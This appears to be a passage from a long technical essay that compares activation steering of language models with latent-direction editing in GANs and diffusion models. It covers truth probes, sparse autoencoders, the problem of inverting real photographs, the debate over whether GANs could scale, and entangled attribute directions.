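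GANSpace also applied principal component analysis, to image generators, but named the directions only after finding them. Zou and colleagues chose the concept first and designed texts in which it would vary. If those texts differ more in some other respect, such as formality, the first component may capture that instead.

### Probes and attention heads

The methods so far change the whole residual stream at a layer. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make the model more truthful by changing only the attention heads related to truth. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head gathers information from other positions and adds its own contribution to the stream.

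To find them, they used 5,918 pairs of questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For every head in LLaMA-7B they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that tries to tell from the head's activations whether an answer is true. They trained it on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many heads did no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3%. They kept the top-scoring heads and changed the output z of each one to

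z′ = z + ασθ

where θ is the direction for truth in that head and σ the spread of the head's activations along it. The strength α therefore counts standard deviations, the unit that Härkönen and colleagues used for their sliders. Heads outside the selection stay as they are.

For θ, Li and colleagues compared the normal of the probe's boundary, as in InterFaceGAN, with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. Panickssery and colleagues describe the method as using the difference of means, in which case the probes are used only to choose the heads. Choosing heads this way resembles how Wu and colleagues ranked StyleGAN2's channels and edited only the best ones.

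A second probe, restricted to directions orthogonal to the first probe's, also did better than chance. So truthfulness in these heads is spread over more than one direction, and a single added vector can capture only part of it.

### Vectors found by training

One can also skip the contrasts and search for a vector that produces the desired text. Subramani and colleagues did this in 2022, before the work on GPT-2-XL. As Turner and colleagues recount, they left the weights of a smaller GPT-2 unchanged and used gradient descent, which improves a set of numbers by many small corrections, to find a vector that made the model write a particular sentence. In symbols, they looked for the vector z that maximises

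Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

where xₜ is the sentence's token at position t and p is the probability that the model gives it when z is added. The search recovered sentences almost perfectly, and arithmetic on the resulting vectors could change a sentence's sentiment. But every new sentence required a new search.

Inversion is the image counterpart of this search. BiPO (bi-directional preference optimisation), a later method, trains a vector for a behaviour instead of a sentence. It uses pairs of complete responses to the same request, one of which shows the behaviour. Training adjusts the vector until adding it makes the response with the behaviour more probable relative to the other, and subtracting it does the opposite. The main methods for finding a GAN direction did not correct it based on the network's output.

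### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder yields many directions at once, before anyone has decided what to steer. It is a separate network that researchers train on a large collection of a language model's activations. It learns to rebuild each activation vector h from a long list of fixed directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction, and each f says how active that feature is. Training pushes most of the f values to zero, so that only a few features account for any one token. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name. To steer with feature number i, they can add its direction, as with any other steering vector, or set the feature to a chosen level c:

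h′ = h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

The second option adjusts for how active the feature already is, which addresses the objection that a fixed addition does not. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation vector instead of adding to it. A pure rotation changes the vector's direction but not its length.

As with GANSpace, researchers find the directions first and name them later. When used for steering, a feature is more like one of StyleGAN2's style channels. But unlike those channels, which are part of StyleGAN2, the features belong to a second network that only approximates the language model, so anything the approximation misses has no feature.

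Sparse autoencoders can also decompose an existing steering vector into features. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes single "truthful" features found in sycophancy vectors. On multiple-choice exam questions, these features were most active on the correct answer 56.1% of the time, while the language model, Phi, answered 68.8% correctly. DeepMind researchers tried replacing anger and wedding steering vectors with features. For anger, a feature gave a better balance between steering the text and damaging it, but the results for weddings were mixed.

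### Where the resemblance to image editing ends

A GAN has only one code to edit, but steering methods differ in which token positions they change. For example, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies the method of Panickssery and colleagues to models of up to 70 billion parameters, but adds the vector at the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's.

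| Work | Positions that receive a vector | Part of the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turner and colleagues | the first few of the prompt, with a different vector at each | one layer |
| Panickssery and colleagues | every position after the prompt | one layer |
| *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* | every position | one layer |
| Li and colleagues | repeated for each new token of the answer | selected attention heads |

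Where the vector is added can determine whether the text makes sense. Turner's group added a wedding vector at the front, in the middle or at the end of the same prompt and generated 100 continuations each time. The average number of wedding words rose from 0.70 at the front to 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end. The first two placements gave coherent text, but the third often gave ungrammatical text. With the vector at the end, the most probable next words after "I went up to my friend and said" included "party", "ceremony" and "dress". These words would make sense after "wedding", but not after "said". The group guessed that adding a vector at the last position gives the model no chance to recover before it has to choose a word.

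A GAN produces its image in one pass, but a language model's output also becomes its input. Once a steered model writes "wedding", that word is part of the text it uses to predict what follows, so it would probably keep writing about weddings for a while even if someone removed the vector. Methods that steer every new token also add the vector again each time. A strength that seems mild for one word can therefore distort a long answer, and a test in which the model picks a single letter cannot detect this. Panickssery and colleagues also tested open-ended answers, and kept to small strengths because larger ones made the writing worse.

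The networks also differ in their training. A GAN is trained on random codes from the whole region it will later draw from, so a moderate edit to a code usually gives another code like those seen in training. Ordinary language models are not trained on activations with a foreign vector added to them. Turner's group believed that GPT-2-XL had never processed anything like the steered activations, and they were surprised that it could combine the results of separate runs at all. The success of GAN editing gave some reason to try the same arithmetic on a language model, but little assurance that it would work.

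### The argument over novelty

The researchers who developed these methods built on different earlier work. Li and colleagues cited the Plug and Play Language Model of 2020, which used a classifier to adjust activations through repeated forward and backward passes through the network. Zou and colleagues drew on neuroscience that studies patterns across whole populations of neurons, and also cited concept editing in image generators. The GPT-2-XL post reproduced a row of White's faces with a widening smile. Others had already steered language models with added vectors found by optimisation, so the group claimed as new only its method of finding them, which was to subtract one recording from another. A section heading still called activation additions "a new way of interacting" with language models.

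One reader, Thomas Kwa, called the work "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen". Another, Dan H, asked for a fuller account of earlier research. He pointed to a 2022 paper that subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and uses the difference as a vector. Turner replied that this method requires fine-tuning and changes the weights, while activation addition does neither.

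The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt then wrote a longer criticism. He praised the post as more thorough than almost everything else on the forum and agreed that it cited most of the relevant branches of research, but he regarded them as variations on one idea. He argued that averaging examples to get a direction is much like taking a single step of gradient descent, and that an idea that works on activations usually works on weights too. Most of the earlier work had been on vision models, and he thought the group had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use that interested them. Turner thanked him and said the comment would improve the planned paper. The paper's review of earlier work opens with latent-space arithmetic in image models, which the post had discussed only in an appendix.

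Steinhardt was right that the operation is the same vector arithmetic in both fields. His argument is weaker against the result, because experiments on image generators could not have shown that a language model would keep writing sensible English with a vector several times the size of its own activations added partway through the network. Steering vectors also had a practical advantage, since they can come from two short runs of the model, while weight vectors require a round of training.

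Turner did not claim to know how useful that would be. In the same thread, he repeated a range of possibilities he had given earlier, when he was steering a small maze-solving network. At the pessimistic end, activation additions would amount to "superficial stylistic edits" and would probably matter less than vectors made from weights. At the optimistic end, they would let people switch a model's priorities on and off while it was running.

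## Getting a real input into the latent space

Inversion, the search for a latent code that reproduces a given photograph, is the first possible cause of the decline. Any error in this step is already in the image before editing begins.

### Searching for a code

One can treat the code as the unknown and search for it by gradient descent. If x is the photograph and d measures the difference between two pictures, the task is

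min over z: d(G(z), x)

Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, did this for StyleGAN. They started from the average code, then repeatedly generated the code's picture, compared it with the photograph and adjusted the code. Their d compared the two pictures pixel by pixel and also compared the activations that each produced in an image classifier. Comparing pixels alone did not lead to good codes.

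The group's earlier attempts with other GANs produced faces that no longer looked like the same people. StyleGAN's W space also gave poor results. The method worked in W+, where each of the 18 layers has its own w. It reproduced a portrait of Barack Obama faithfully, apart from some smoothing and a few missing details. The search was still sensitive to framing, and shifting a face about 150 pixels to one side could prevent it from finding a valid face.

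Every photograph needs its own search. *High-Fidelity GAN Inversion for Image Attribute Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a time of 156 seconds. Training a separate encoder for the GAN avoids this wait. One widely used encoder, pSp, took about a tenth of a second, but its reconstructions were less accurate. Some methods use an encoder for the first guess and a search to refine it, such as iGAN (2016), which is included in the survey *Image Inversion* (2025).

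### Faithful codes that edit badly

W+ can reproduce more photographs than W because it has 18 times as many numbers to adjust. But StyleGAN's training mostly gives all the layers the same w, so a code that differs from layer to layer can be far from the codes the generator was trained on. Abdal and colleagues found that a generator trained only on faces could reproduce a car. When they blended the car's code with the code of another kind of object, the outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate images. They suspected that the early layers were still drawing something like a face and the later layers were painting over it. Adding a smile direction to such a code is unlikely to produce a sensible edit.

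Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, called this the distortion-editability trade-off, where distortion means the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction. In one demonstration, they generated a car from a code in W and edited it successfully. They then inverted the picture into W+ and applied the same edits, which warped the car's body. Since the inversion had reproduced the original picture almost exactly, the warping came from the new code.

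To measure the trade-off, they compared an encoder that could use W+ freely with e4e, which was penalized during training for giving different layers different codes. e4e was also trained against a discriminator that learned to distinguish its codes from real ones in W. They then showed 87 people pairs of pictures, one from each encoder, and asked which was more realistic.

| Measure | Free encoder | e4e |
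| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible difference from the photograph, faces (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Visible difference from the photograph, horses | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Choices for its unedited reconstructions, faces | 43.67% | 56.33% |
| Choices for its edited pictures, faces | 14.33% | 85.67% |
| Choices for its edited pictures, horses | 13.50% | 86.50% |

Staying close to W made the copies less faithful but the edits much more convincing. Survey participants judged only realism, so a believable picture of the wrong person would have scored well. The two automatic measures of realism didn't help because they gave conflicting results for the edited faces.

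Wang and colleagues attributed the loss of detail to compression. A code in W+ has 9,216 numbers, while a colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than three million. They found that the lost details were mostly those specific to one photograph, such as its background, make-up and lighting. Much larger codes gave nearly perfect copies, but edits to them turned out badly. So they kept the small code for editing and sent the missing details to the generator separately, through a network that shifted them to fit the edited face.

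Details can also be stored in the random noise that StyleGAN adds at each layer. *Image2StyleGAN++* (2019) reports that optimising this noise raised the fidelity of reconstructions from about 20 decibels to as much as 45, which makes the squared pixel error about 300 times smaller. But moving the code along a latent direction doesn't change the noise, so if an edit turned the head, details stored in the noise would not turn with it.

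### Changing the generator to fit the photograph

The third route leaves the code where it edits well and changes the generator. Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, compared this to throwing a dart and then moving the board. They first searched W for the code w_p, the pivot, that came closest to the photograph. Then they held the pivot fixed and trained the generator's weights θ until it drew the photograph from that code:

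1. min over w: d(G(w; θ), x), with θ fixed
2. min over θ: d(G(w_p; θ), x), with w_p fixed

An optional penalty kept the generator's pictures for other codes close to what they had been. Existing directions still worked on the tuned generator.

The group tested the method on 1,000 photographs of celebrities, with a face-recognition network to score how well each person's identity survived:

| Measure | Search in W | Search in W+ | e4e | Pivotal tuning |
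| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity after inversion | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Turn of the head from the same edit | 15° | 11.15° | 14.6° | 14.86° |
| Identity after a single edit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Identity after a 10° turn | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The second row shows the trade-off, where the same step along the same direction turned the head about a quarter less in W+ than in W. Pivotal tuning kept nearly the full turn and gave the best likeness. Its lead over W+ in identity shrank to 0.01 when every method had to turn the head by 10°, so its advantage is smaller than the third row suggests. A face-recognition score also doesn't measure much of what people notice in a photograph. In the group's examples, only pivotal tuning reproduced face paint and a hand near the face.

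Pivotal tuning took just under three minutes per photograph on one graphics processor and produced a generator altered for that person. Roich and colleagues thought this would suit a film's casting team, who work with the same few faces. They wanted a tool for the general public to use a network that did the same job in one pass.

### What went missing

Some things disappear because the generator cannot produce them. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied a GAN trained on photographs of churches. They compared 10,000 generated pictures with 10,000 real ones, using a network that labels each pixel by object type, and found that people, cars and fences took up a smaller share of the generated pictures than of the real ones. When they inverted real photographs containing these objects, the people and fences were replaced by plausible scenery rather than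 blurred or deformed.

A poor search could have caused the same omissions, so the group tested its method on pictures the GAN had generated, for which a perfect code was known to exist. The method reconstructed them almost perfectly. For real photographs, the search could also adjust the activations of an inner layer, which gave it more freedom than ordinary inversion. If the later layers still couldn't produce a fence, then no latent code could make the GAN produce one.

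Tov and colleagues give a smaller example of the same kind, a white horse with a saddle. The free encoder kept the saddle but gave the horse an unrealistic head, while e4e produced a realistic head but lost the saddle.

Inversion was therefore a burden on anyone who wanted to edit their own photographs, and it probably drove some of them away. *Gradual Residuals Alignment* (2024) still describes combining faithful detail with good edits as the critical challenge of GAN inversion. But inversion alone probably did not end GAN editing, because pivotal tuning had made many difficult faces editable by 2021, and researchers went on to develop inversion methods for diffusion models, which *Image Inversion* also covers. A later kind of editor removed the inversion step for users by taking the photograph and a written instruction directly.

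### Why steering needs no inversion

With the strength α set to zero, a GAN edit still returns the reconstruction, which is already missing the saddle. In a language model, by contrast, h + 0v is h, so the model writes exactly what it would have written without steering.

A prompt is already a valid input to a language model, and an ordinary forward pass produces the activations that steering changes. Nobody has to search for them, train an encoder or alter the weights to fit a particular prompt.

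The activations also keep the whole prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token position, under standard assumptions about how a transformer is initialized and trained. They compared the vectors from 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches. They also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at one layer by trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

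The proof does not show that a model makes good use of all the information in its activations. Two prompts can have different vectors that are very close together, and later layers may process them the same way. But this limits the unsteered model just as much, so it isn't an added drawback of steering. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) addresses the difficult problem of getting from activations back to text, which steering doesn't require.

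Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a steering vector almost surely creates an activation that no prompt could produce. A language model's activations leave their normal range only when someone adds the vector, whereas a GAN code in W+ can be outside the generator's normal range before the edit begins.

Language models would need inversion only for editing finished text by arithmetic, as with the sentence vectors of Subramani and colleagues. Every sentence would need a new search for its vector, which is the same problem people face when editing a real photo with a GAN. The common steering methods don't need inversion because they change what the model writes next. The problem of inversion is therefore no reason to expect those methods to decline, however much it hurt GAN editing.

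### When contrast prompts miss the concept

A critic could answer that language models do have an inversion problem, but for concepts instead of inputs. To steer towards formality, someone must find prompts that make the model represent formality, and those prompts may also evoke other concepts. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example pair of prompts, "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and "Text a friend about how the quarter went". The two differ in formality, but also in the reader and the medium, so a contrast can contain concepts that nobody intended. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split vectors made from average differences. From one set of biomedical questions, it obtained separate vectors for disease, research and treatment, among others. The split is not unique,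 and language models judged what each part meant.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how badly this can mislead. They asked a small Llama model whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model was nearly always right when the statement followed, as when Alice is a friend of Bob and so Bob is a friend of Alice. It was always wrong when there was a contradiction, such as Alice being married to Bob and therefore to herself. They made a steering vector by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers. Adding it only to the questions about contradictions raised accuracy on them to 100%, which looked like a repair of the model's reasoning. When they added the same vector to questions the model already handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because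 the vector had captured a preference for the answer "contradiction" and the model now gave that answer even where there was no contradiction.

This serious fault lies in the direction v, not in the starting point h. The model had encoded the questions about friendship well enough to answer 99.6% of them correctly, and it would do so again once the vector was removed. GAN editors had the same problem with their smile vectors, and they had the problem of inversion as well.

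Inversion also has to succeed on each new photograph, while a good steering vector can work for many prompts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that vectors improved as the number of contrasting examples grew, and these examples need to be collected only once per concept. But more or better examples will not make every concept easy to steer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering worked well where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and poorly where they scattered. A thesis on the same 36 sets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven styles of contrast prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall, and a behaviour that was hard to steer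 with one style tended to be hard with the others. The thesis attributes this to behaviours that no single direction represents well, a problem that encoding the prompt perfectly would not fix.

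## Whether GANs lost because they could not scale

The GANs used for editing worked best on one kind of picture at a time, such as faces, while the systems that replaced them could generate almost anything. If GANs could never have learned that much variety, latent directions would have gone out of use with them, however good the edits were. Researchers disagree about whether GANs failed to scale up or people stopped trying to scale them.

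### The evidence that GANs scale badly

Neither network in a GAN has a fixed target, because the generator learns from the discriminator's verdicts and the discriminator changes as the generator improves. One network can overpower the other, or the generator can settle on a few kinds of picture that happen to fool its opponent. A diffusion model has a task that stays the same throughout training. The training program adds random noise ε to a real picture, and the network tries to predict that noise, with the error

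‖ε_θ(xₜ, t) − ε‖²

where xₜ is the noisy picture, t the noise level and ε_θ the network's prediction.

In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained BigGAN on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its pictures improved greatly when they used wider layers and eight times as many images per training step. But training now collapsed after a while, so they kept copies of the model from before the collapse. A penalty on the discriminator could prevent the collapse, but at its usual strength it lowered one standard measure of quality by 45%.

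StyleGAN had trouble with varied images. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, StyleGAN2 had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 49.20, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN, according to figures collected in *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022). FID compares the activations that real and generated pictures produce in an image classifier, and lower is better.

The best-known comparison of GANs with diffusion models is *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021). It tests a diffusion model against BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN, on ImageNet at three image sizes. It also measures recall, the share of real pictures that fall within the range of what a model generates.

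| Measure | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 512 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FID, BigGAN-deep | 6.02 | 6.95 | 8.43 |
| FID, diffusion | 5.91 | 10.94 | 23.24 |
| FID, diffusion with guidance | 2.97 | 4.59 | 7.72 |
| Recall, BigGAN-deep | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Recall, diffusion with guidance | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

With guidance, a separate classifier nudges the picture towards the requested category at every step. The diffusion model did clearly worse than BigGAN-deep at the two larger image sizes without guidance, but did better at all three sizes with it. The guided model also covered more of the variety in the real photographs, including lone flamingos and fish that nobody was holding, which BigGAN-deep tended to leave out.

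"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" suggests a broader result than the experiment can support. The diffusion model and the GAN trained on the same photographs, so the scores don't show how either would have done with a hundred times as many. Dhariwal and Nichol wrote that the drawbacks of GANs make them "difficult to scale and apply to new domains", but they did not test how GANs scale, and they relied on papers from 2016 and 2018 for the claim that GANs are hard to train.

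Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether GANs could scale in *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*. When they made a text-conditioned StyleGAN2 5.7 times larger, its FID worsened from 29.91 to 34.07. They reported that simply enlarging StyleGAN soon makes training unstable. Adding ordinary attention layers, which diffusion models already used, often made training collapse.

### The argument that researchers abandoned them

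In *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, Gwern draws the opposite lesson from the BigGAN paper. Brock and colleagues had also trained BigGAN on 292 million photographs from JFT-300M, a much larger dataset than ImageNet. Training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps without the heavy regularization that ImageNet had required. Widening the model from 99 million to 356 million parameters improved its FID on JFT-300M from 23.48 to 13.75, while the same change had brought no benefit on ImageNet. Brock and colleagues concluded only that larger datasets "may partially alleviate" the instability.

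Gwern attributes much of the instability to training on too few pictures, which the networks can memorise. One of BigGAN's measurements fits this well. On ImageNet, the discriminator was right about more than 98% of the pictures it had trained on but only 50% to 55% of photographs it had never seen, which is about as good as guessing.

In 2020 Gwern, Shawn Presser and others, working informally as Tensorfork, also trained two GANs on a combined set of about 110 million photographs, portraits and anime drawings. BigGAN trained stably and kept improving, though a programming error held back its quality and the group stopped training it long before it had finished learning. StyleGAN2 was also stable, but its pictures looked mostly like "suggestive blobs".

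These runs are good evidence that a large, varied dataset does not make GAN training collapse, but much weaker evidence that the results would have been good. The blobs even support the view that GANs could not scale, because StyleGAN2 was the model that many editors used, and a network can train without collapsing and still fail to learn what a varied dataset contains. Gwern asked other researchers for examples of large GAN runs that had failed and received none, but people rarely publish failed runs. More useful evidence comes from Brock, BigGAN's first author, who told Gwern that BigGAN had not run into problems and that he had moved on to other work because his interests changed.

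Two projects showed that redesigned GANs could handle variety. Sauer and colleagues blamed StyleGAN's training method for its failure on ImageNet. They shortened the random code from 512 numbers to 64, trained at low resolution first, and gave the discriminators features from networks already trained to recognise objects. The resulting model, StyleGAN-XL, had an FID of 2.30 at 256 pixels, better than the 3.94 of Dhariwal and Nichol's best system. This score may overstate its quality, because FID uses a classifier trained on ImageNet and so did StyleGAN-XL's discriminators. But StyleGAN-XL also came out ahead when the group replaced that classifier with a random, untrained network. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023), which also used human judgements, rated it about equal to DiT, a later diffusion model with four times as many parameters.

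Kang and colleagues then built GigaGAN, a text-to-image GAN with a billion parameters. Much of its improvement over StyleGAN2 came from the design. An enlarged StyleGAN2 with 159 million parameters had an FID of 34.07 (lower is better), while their redesigned network, with 162 million parameters and equally long training, reached 19.18. The full model scored 9.09 on a standard set of captioned photographs, compared with 9.62 for Stable Diffusion and 10.39 for DALL·E 2. It generated an image in 0.13 seconds, compared with 2.9 for Stable Diffusion, and took somewhat less compute to train. Yet Kang and colleagues said that its images did not look as good as DALL·E 2's and that it was worse at combining the things a prompt asked for, differences that the FID scores did not reflect.

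Both sides are therefore partly right, since the original StyleGAN did not scale to varied pictures, but GANs in general could scale if redesigned. StyleGAN-XL came out in early 2022, but GigaGAN, which could generate pictures from arbitrary text prompts, did not appear until 2023. By then DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion were already popular and, as Kang and colleagues noted, the largest datasets and computing budgets were going to other kinds of model.

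### Adversarial training since 2025

Later work has removed several of the old obstacles. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025), the discriminator judges each generated picture against a real one:

E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))]

Here x is a real picture, D gives a score for realism, and f is a fixed curve. In the usual version, the generator only has to get its pictures past a single boundary, which it can do by making just a few types of picture. Comparing pairs makes this much harder. With penalties that keep the discriminator's scores from changing too abruptly, the new version produced all 1,000 kinds of image in a test set, whereas the classic version with the same penalties produced 693. The group's model, R3GAN, also beat StyleGAN2 on faces, with an FID of 2.75 against 3.78. But the group had removed StyleGAN's mapping network and styles to keep the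 design simple, and warned that this made the model unsuitable for direct use in image editing. They had not yet tested it on large ImageNet pictures or on text prompts.

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, studied scale itself. They found that a larger GAN often fails to train with a smaller one's settings, because each training step changes the output of a wider network more. Their remedy is to shrink the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, in proportion to the width:

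η = η₀ · C₀ / C

where η₀ and C₀ are the learning rate and width of a small model that already works, and C is the width of the new one. With this rule and extra training signals for the early layers, larger models were consistently better. FID fell roughly as the computing power used for training to the power −0.456, so doubling the computing power lowers it by about 27%. Gwern had complained that nobody had published such a law for GANs. The largest model scored 2.18 on ImageNet with a single pass through the network. The best diffusion model in the comparison scored 1.35, but needed 500 passes. The new GAN also kept a compact code of 64 numbers, along which pictures change smoothly.

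More often, developers now use a discriminator to improve or speed up a diffusion model. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained a copy of SDXL, a diffusion model that takes many steps, to produce a picture in one step. The training signal came only from a discriminator, and the copy had a better FID than the original. Training still collapsed when the discriminator had an ordinary transformer on top, until they limited how sharply it could react to small changes. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) applies the approach to video. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a discriminator to improve already trained models related to diffusion models, and lowered one model's guidance-free FID from 8.26 to 3.63.

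The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes GANs as "no longer the frontier paradigm", though still useful in industry for their speed and fine latent control. The revival of adversarial training hasn't restored that control to the models most people use. The one-step version of SDXL is as fast as a GAN, but it keeps the architecture of a diffusion model, so it has no StyleGAN-like latent code to edit.

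### What editors lost with the generator

A direction in StyleGAN's W space works only in the network that takes w as input, and a diffusion model has no comparable code to add it to. Sauer and colleagues noted in 2022 that earlier work on GAN editing was not directly applicable to diffusion models. Someone who switched to a diffusion model for better pictures could not use the directions they had collected for StyleGAN.

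Scale also affected people who edited images with GANs before they switched. A face model cannot edit a photograph of a street, so editing varied pictures required a generator trained on more than faces. StyleGAN-XL partly met this need. It describes inverting ImageNet photographs, refining the result with pivotal tuning, and then applying directions found by GANSpace, but it reports that good edits in W were noticeably easier to make with StyleGAN2. GigaGAN accepted text and also kept a w code, which Kang and colleagues used to combine the layout of one picture with the style of another. Text and latent editing can evidently work in the same generator, but GigaGAN's pictures were worse than those of its rivals.

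### Directions inside diffusion models

Researchers soon looked for directions in the new models. Many early diffusion models used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture to a small grid of activations and expands it again, with side connections that carry detail past the narrow middle. In 2022 a method called Asyrp showed that changing the activations in this bottleneck, known as h-space, changes what the picture shows. As *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) explains, Asyrp first runs the diffusion process backwards to find the noise that leads to a given photograph. It then removes the noise again, with an edit at each of the early steps:

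xₜ₋₁ = a · P(hₜ + Δhₜ) + D(hₜ)

Here P is the network's current estimate of the finished picture, a is a number set by the noise schedule, and D is a term that adds back some of the predicted noise. hₜ is the bottleneck activation, and Δhₜ is the change made to it. The edit goes only into P because the same change in D would largely cancel it.

Simple arithmetic works in diffusion models too. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that adding a difference vector to the bottleneck activations, known as h-space, can add a smile to a picture. It also notes that h-space determines most of a picture's high-level content, but not the whole picture. Researchers also found directions without labels, as GANSpace did. In 2026, *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* used h-space to guide pictures towards an artist's style, and found that the activations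 for different artists stayed in separate clusters as the noise increased.

These directions are less convenient than StyleGAN's. Asyrp trains a separate small network to produce Δhₜ for each attribute. Adding a vector also changes the length of the activation:

‖h + λΔh‖² = ‖h‖² + 2λ(h·Δh) + λ²‖Δh‖²

Even if Δh is orthogonal to h, so that the middle term is zero, adding it makes h longer. The U-Net's skip connections carry activations whose size normally matches the bottleneck's, and a mismatch produces visible artifacts.

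Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, tried to transfer StyleGAN's controls to a diffusion model. They inverted a photograph into StyleGAN2 and generated two versions of it, one plain and one with a single style channel changed. They then added identical noise to both, passed them through the diffusion model's U-Net, and measured how the edit had rotated the bottleneck activation. They compared the two generated images with each other rather than with the photograph, which kept StyleGAN's reconstruction errors out of the measurement. They then trained a new network to predict the matching rotation for the photograph itself. A single network handled many attributes, and the edits beat those of the other methods they tested. So a StyleGAN direction can be transferred to a diffusion model, but only through a network trained to translate it. Even in 2026, the group still used a GAN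 as the source of its clean controls.

### Steering and prompting share a model

In image generation, people who wanted the most capable model had to give up their latent directions. People who steer Llama and people who prompt it use the same weights, so if a better Llama appears, both can switch to it, and neither has to accept worse text to keep their method of control. Steering may still lose to prompting in a direct comparison, or work less well as models grow, but those would be weaknesses of steering itself, and the failure of an enlarged StyleGAN2 is not evidence of them.

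A new architecture could change this by making existing steering vectors as useless as StyleGAN directions were in a diffusion model. Steering itself would probably still work if the new model's activations represented concepts as directions, since researchers were editing images in diffusion models' h-space about a year and a half after Dhariwal and Nichol's paper. In some architectures, the vector could even be added in the same place. Mamba, for example, has no attention layers, but its layers still add their results to a running vector. A model that wrote by gradually removing noise from a whole passage would be harder to steer, because researchers would also have to choose the steps at which to intervene.

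The history of h-space suggests that such moves may be needed repeatedly. Many newer diffusion models, including DiT, use a transformer in place of the U-Net and so lack the bottleneck that h-space relies on. Methods that depend on one part of a network are vulnerable to any redesign that removes it. Adding a vector to the residual stream is safer than most, because the residual stream has remained through many changes to the layers around it.

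Steering vectors can also stop working when a new model keeps the same architecture. Training determines what each direction in the residual stream means, so a separately trained model may use different directions, or its stream may have a different width. Vectors have failed to transfer even between versions of Google's Gemini. Because a prompt is text, users can try it unchanged on the next model.

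How much this matters depends on how someone made the vector. Activation addition needs two short runs of the new model, and averaging over hundreds of question pairs needs hundreds of runs. A program can repeat either method without new labels. A sparse autoencoder takes much more work to replace, because someone has to train it again and work out what the new features mean. Developers also have to retest the layer and strength of every vector. People who edited GAN images had to do similar work for each new generator, but GANSpace could find a new set of components in minutes, so recomputing directions probably didn't drive many of them away. Still, a company that changes its language model every few months would have to repeat this work each time, and a written instruction may avoid it.

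Recomputing a vector also requires access to the new model's activations, which a developer who uses the model through an online service may not have. Large image models can be inaccessible too. The BigGAN trained on JFT-300M was the best evidence that GANs could scale, but DeepMind never released it, so nobody outside the company could search it for directions.

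## Entangled directions and side effects

Moving along a direction often changes more than the attribute it is named for, even with full access to the model's internals. When Shen and colleagues made Progressive GAN's faces older, the faces also tended to become male, and adding glasses changed a person's apparent age and gender. This entanglement is the third possible cause of the decline.

### Attributes that occur together

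Much of the entanglement comes from the training photographs. Progressive GAN learned from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits in which older men are especially likely to wear glasses. A generator that matches the photographs has to reproduce that pattern. Shen and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of attributes in 500,000 generated faces and compared it with the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

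| Pair of attributes | Correlation in generated faces | Cosine between directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender and glasses | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Age and gender | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Age and glasses | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Smile and age | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Pose and glasses | 0.00 | −0.04 |

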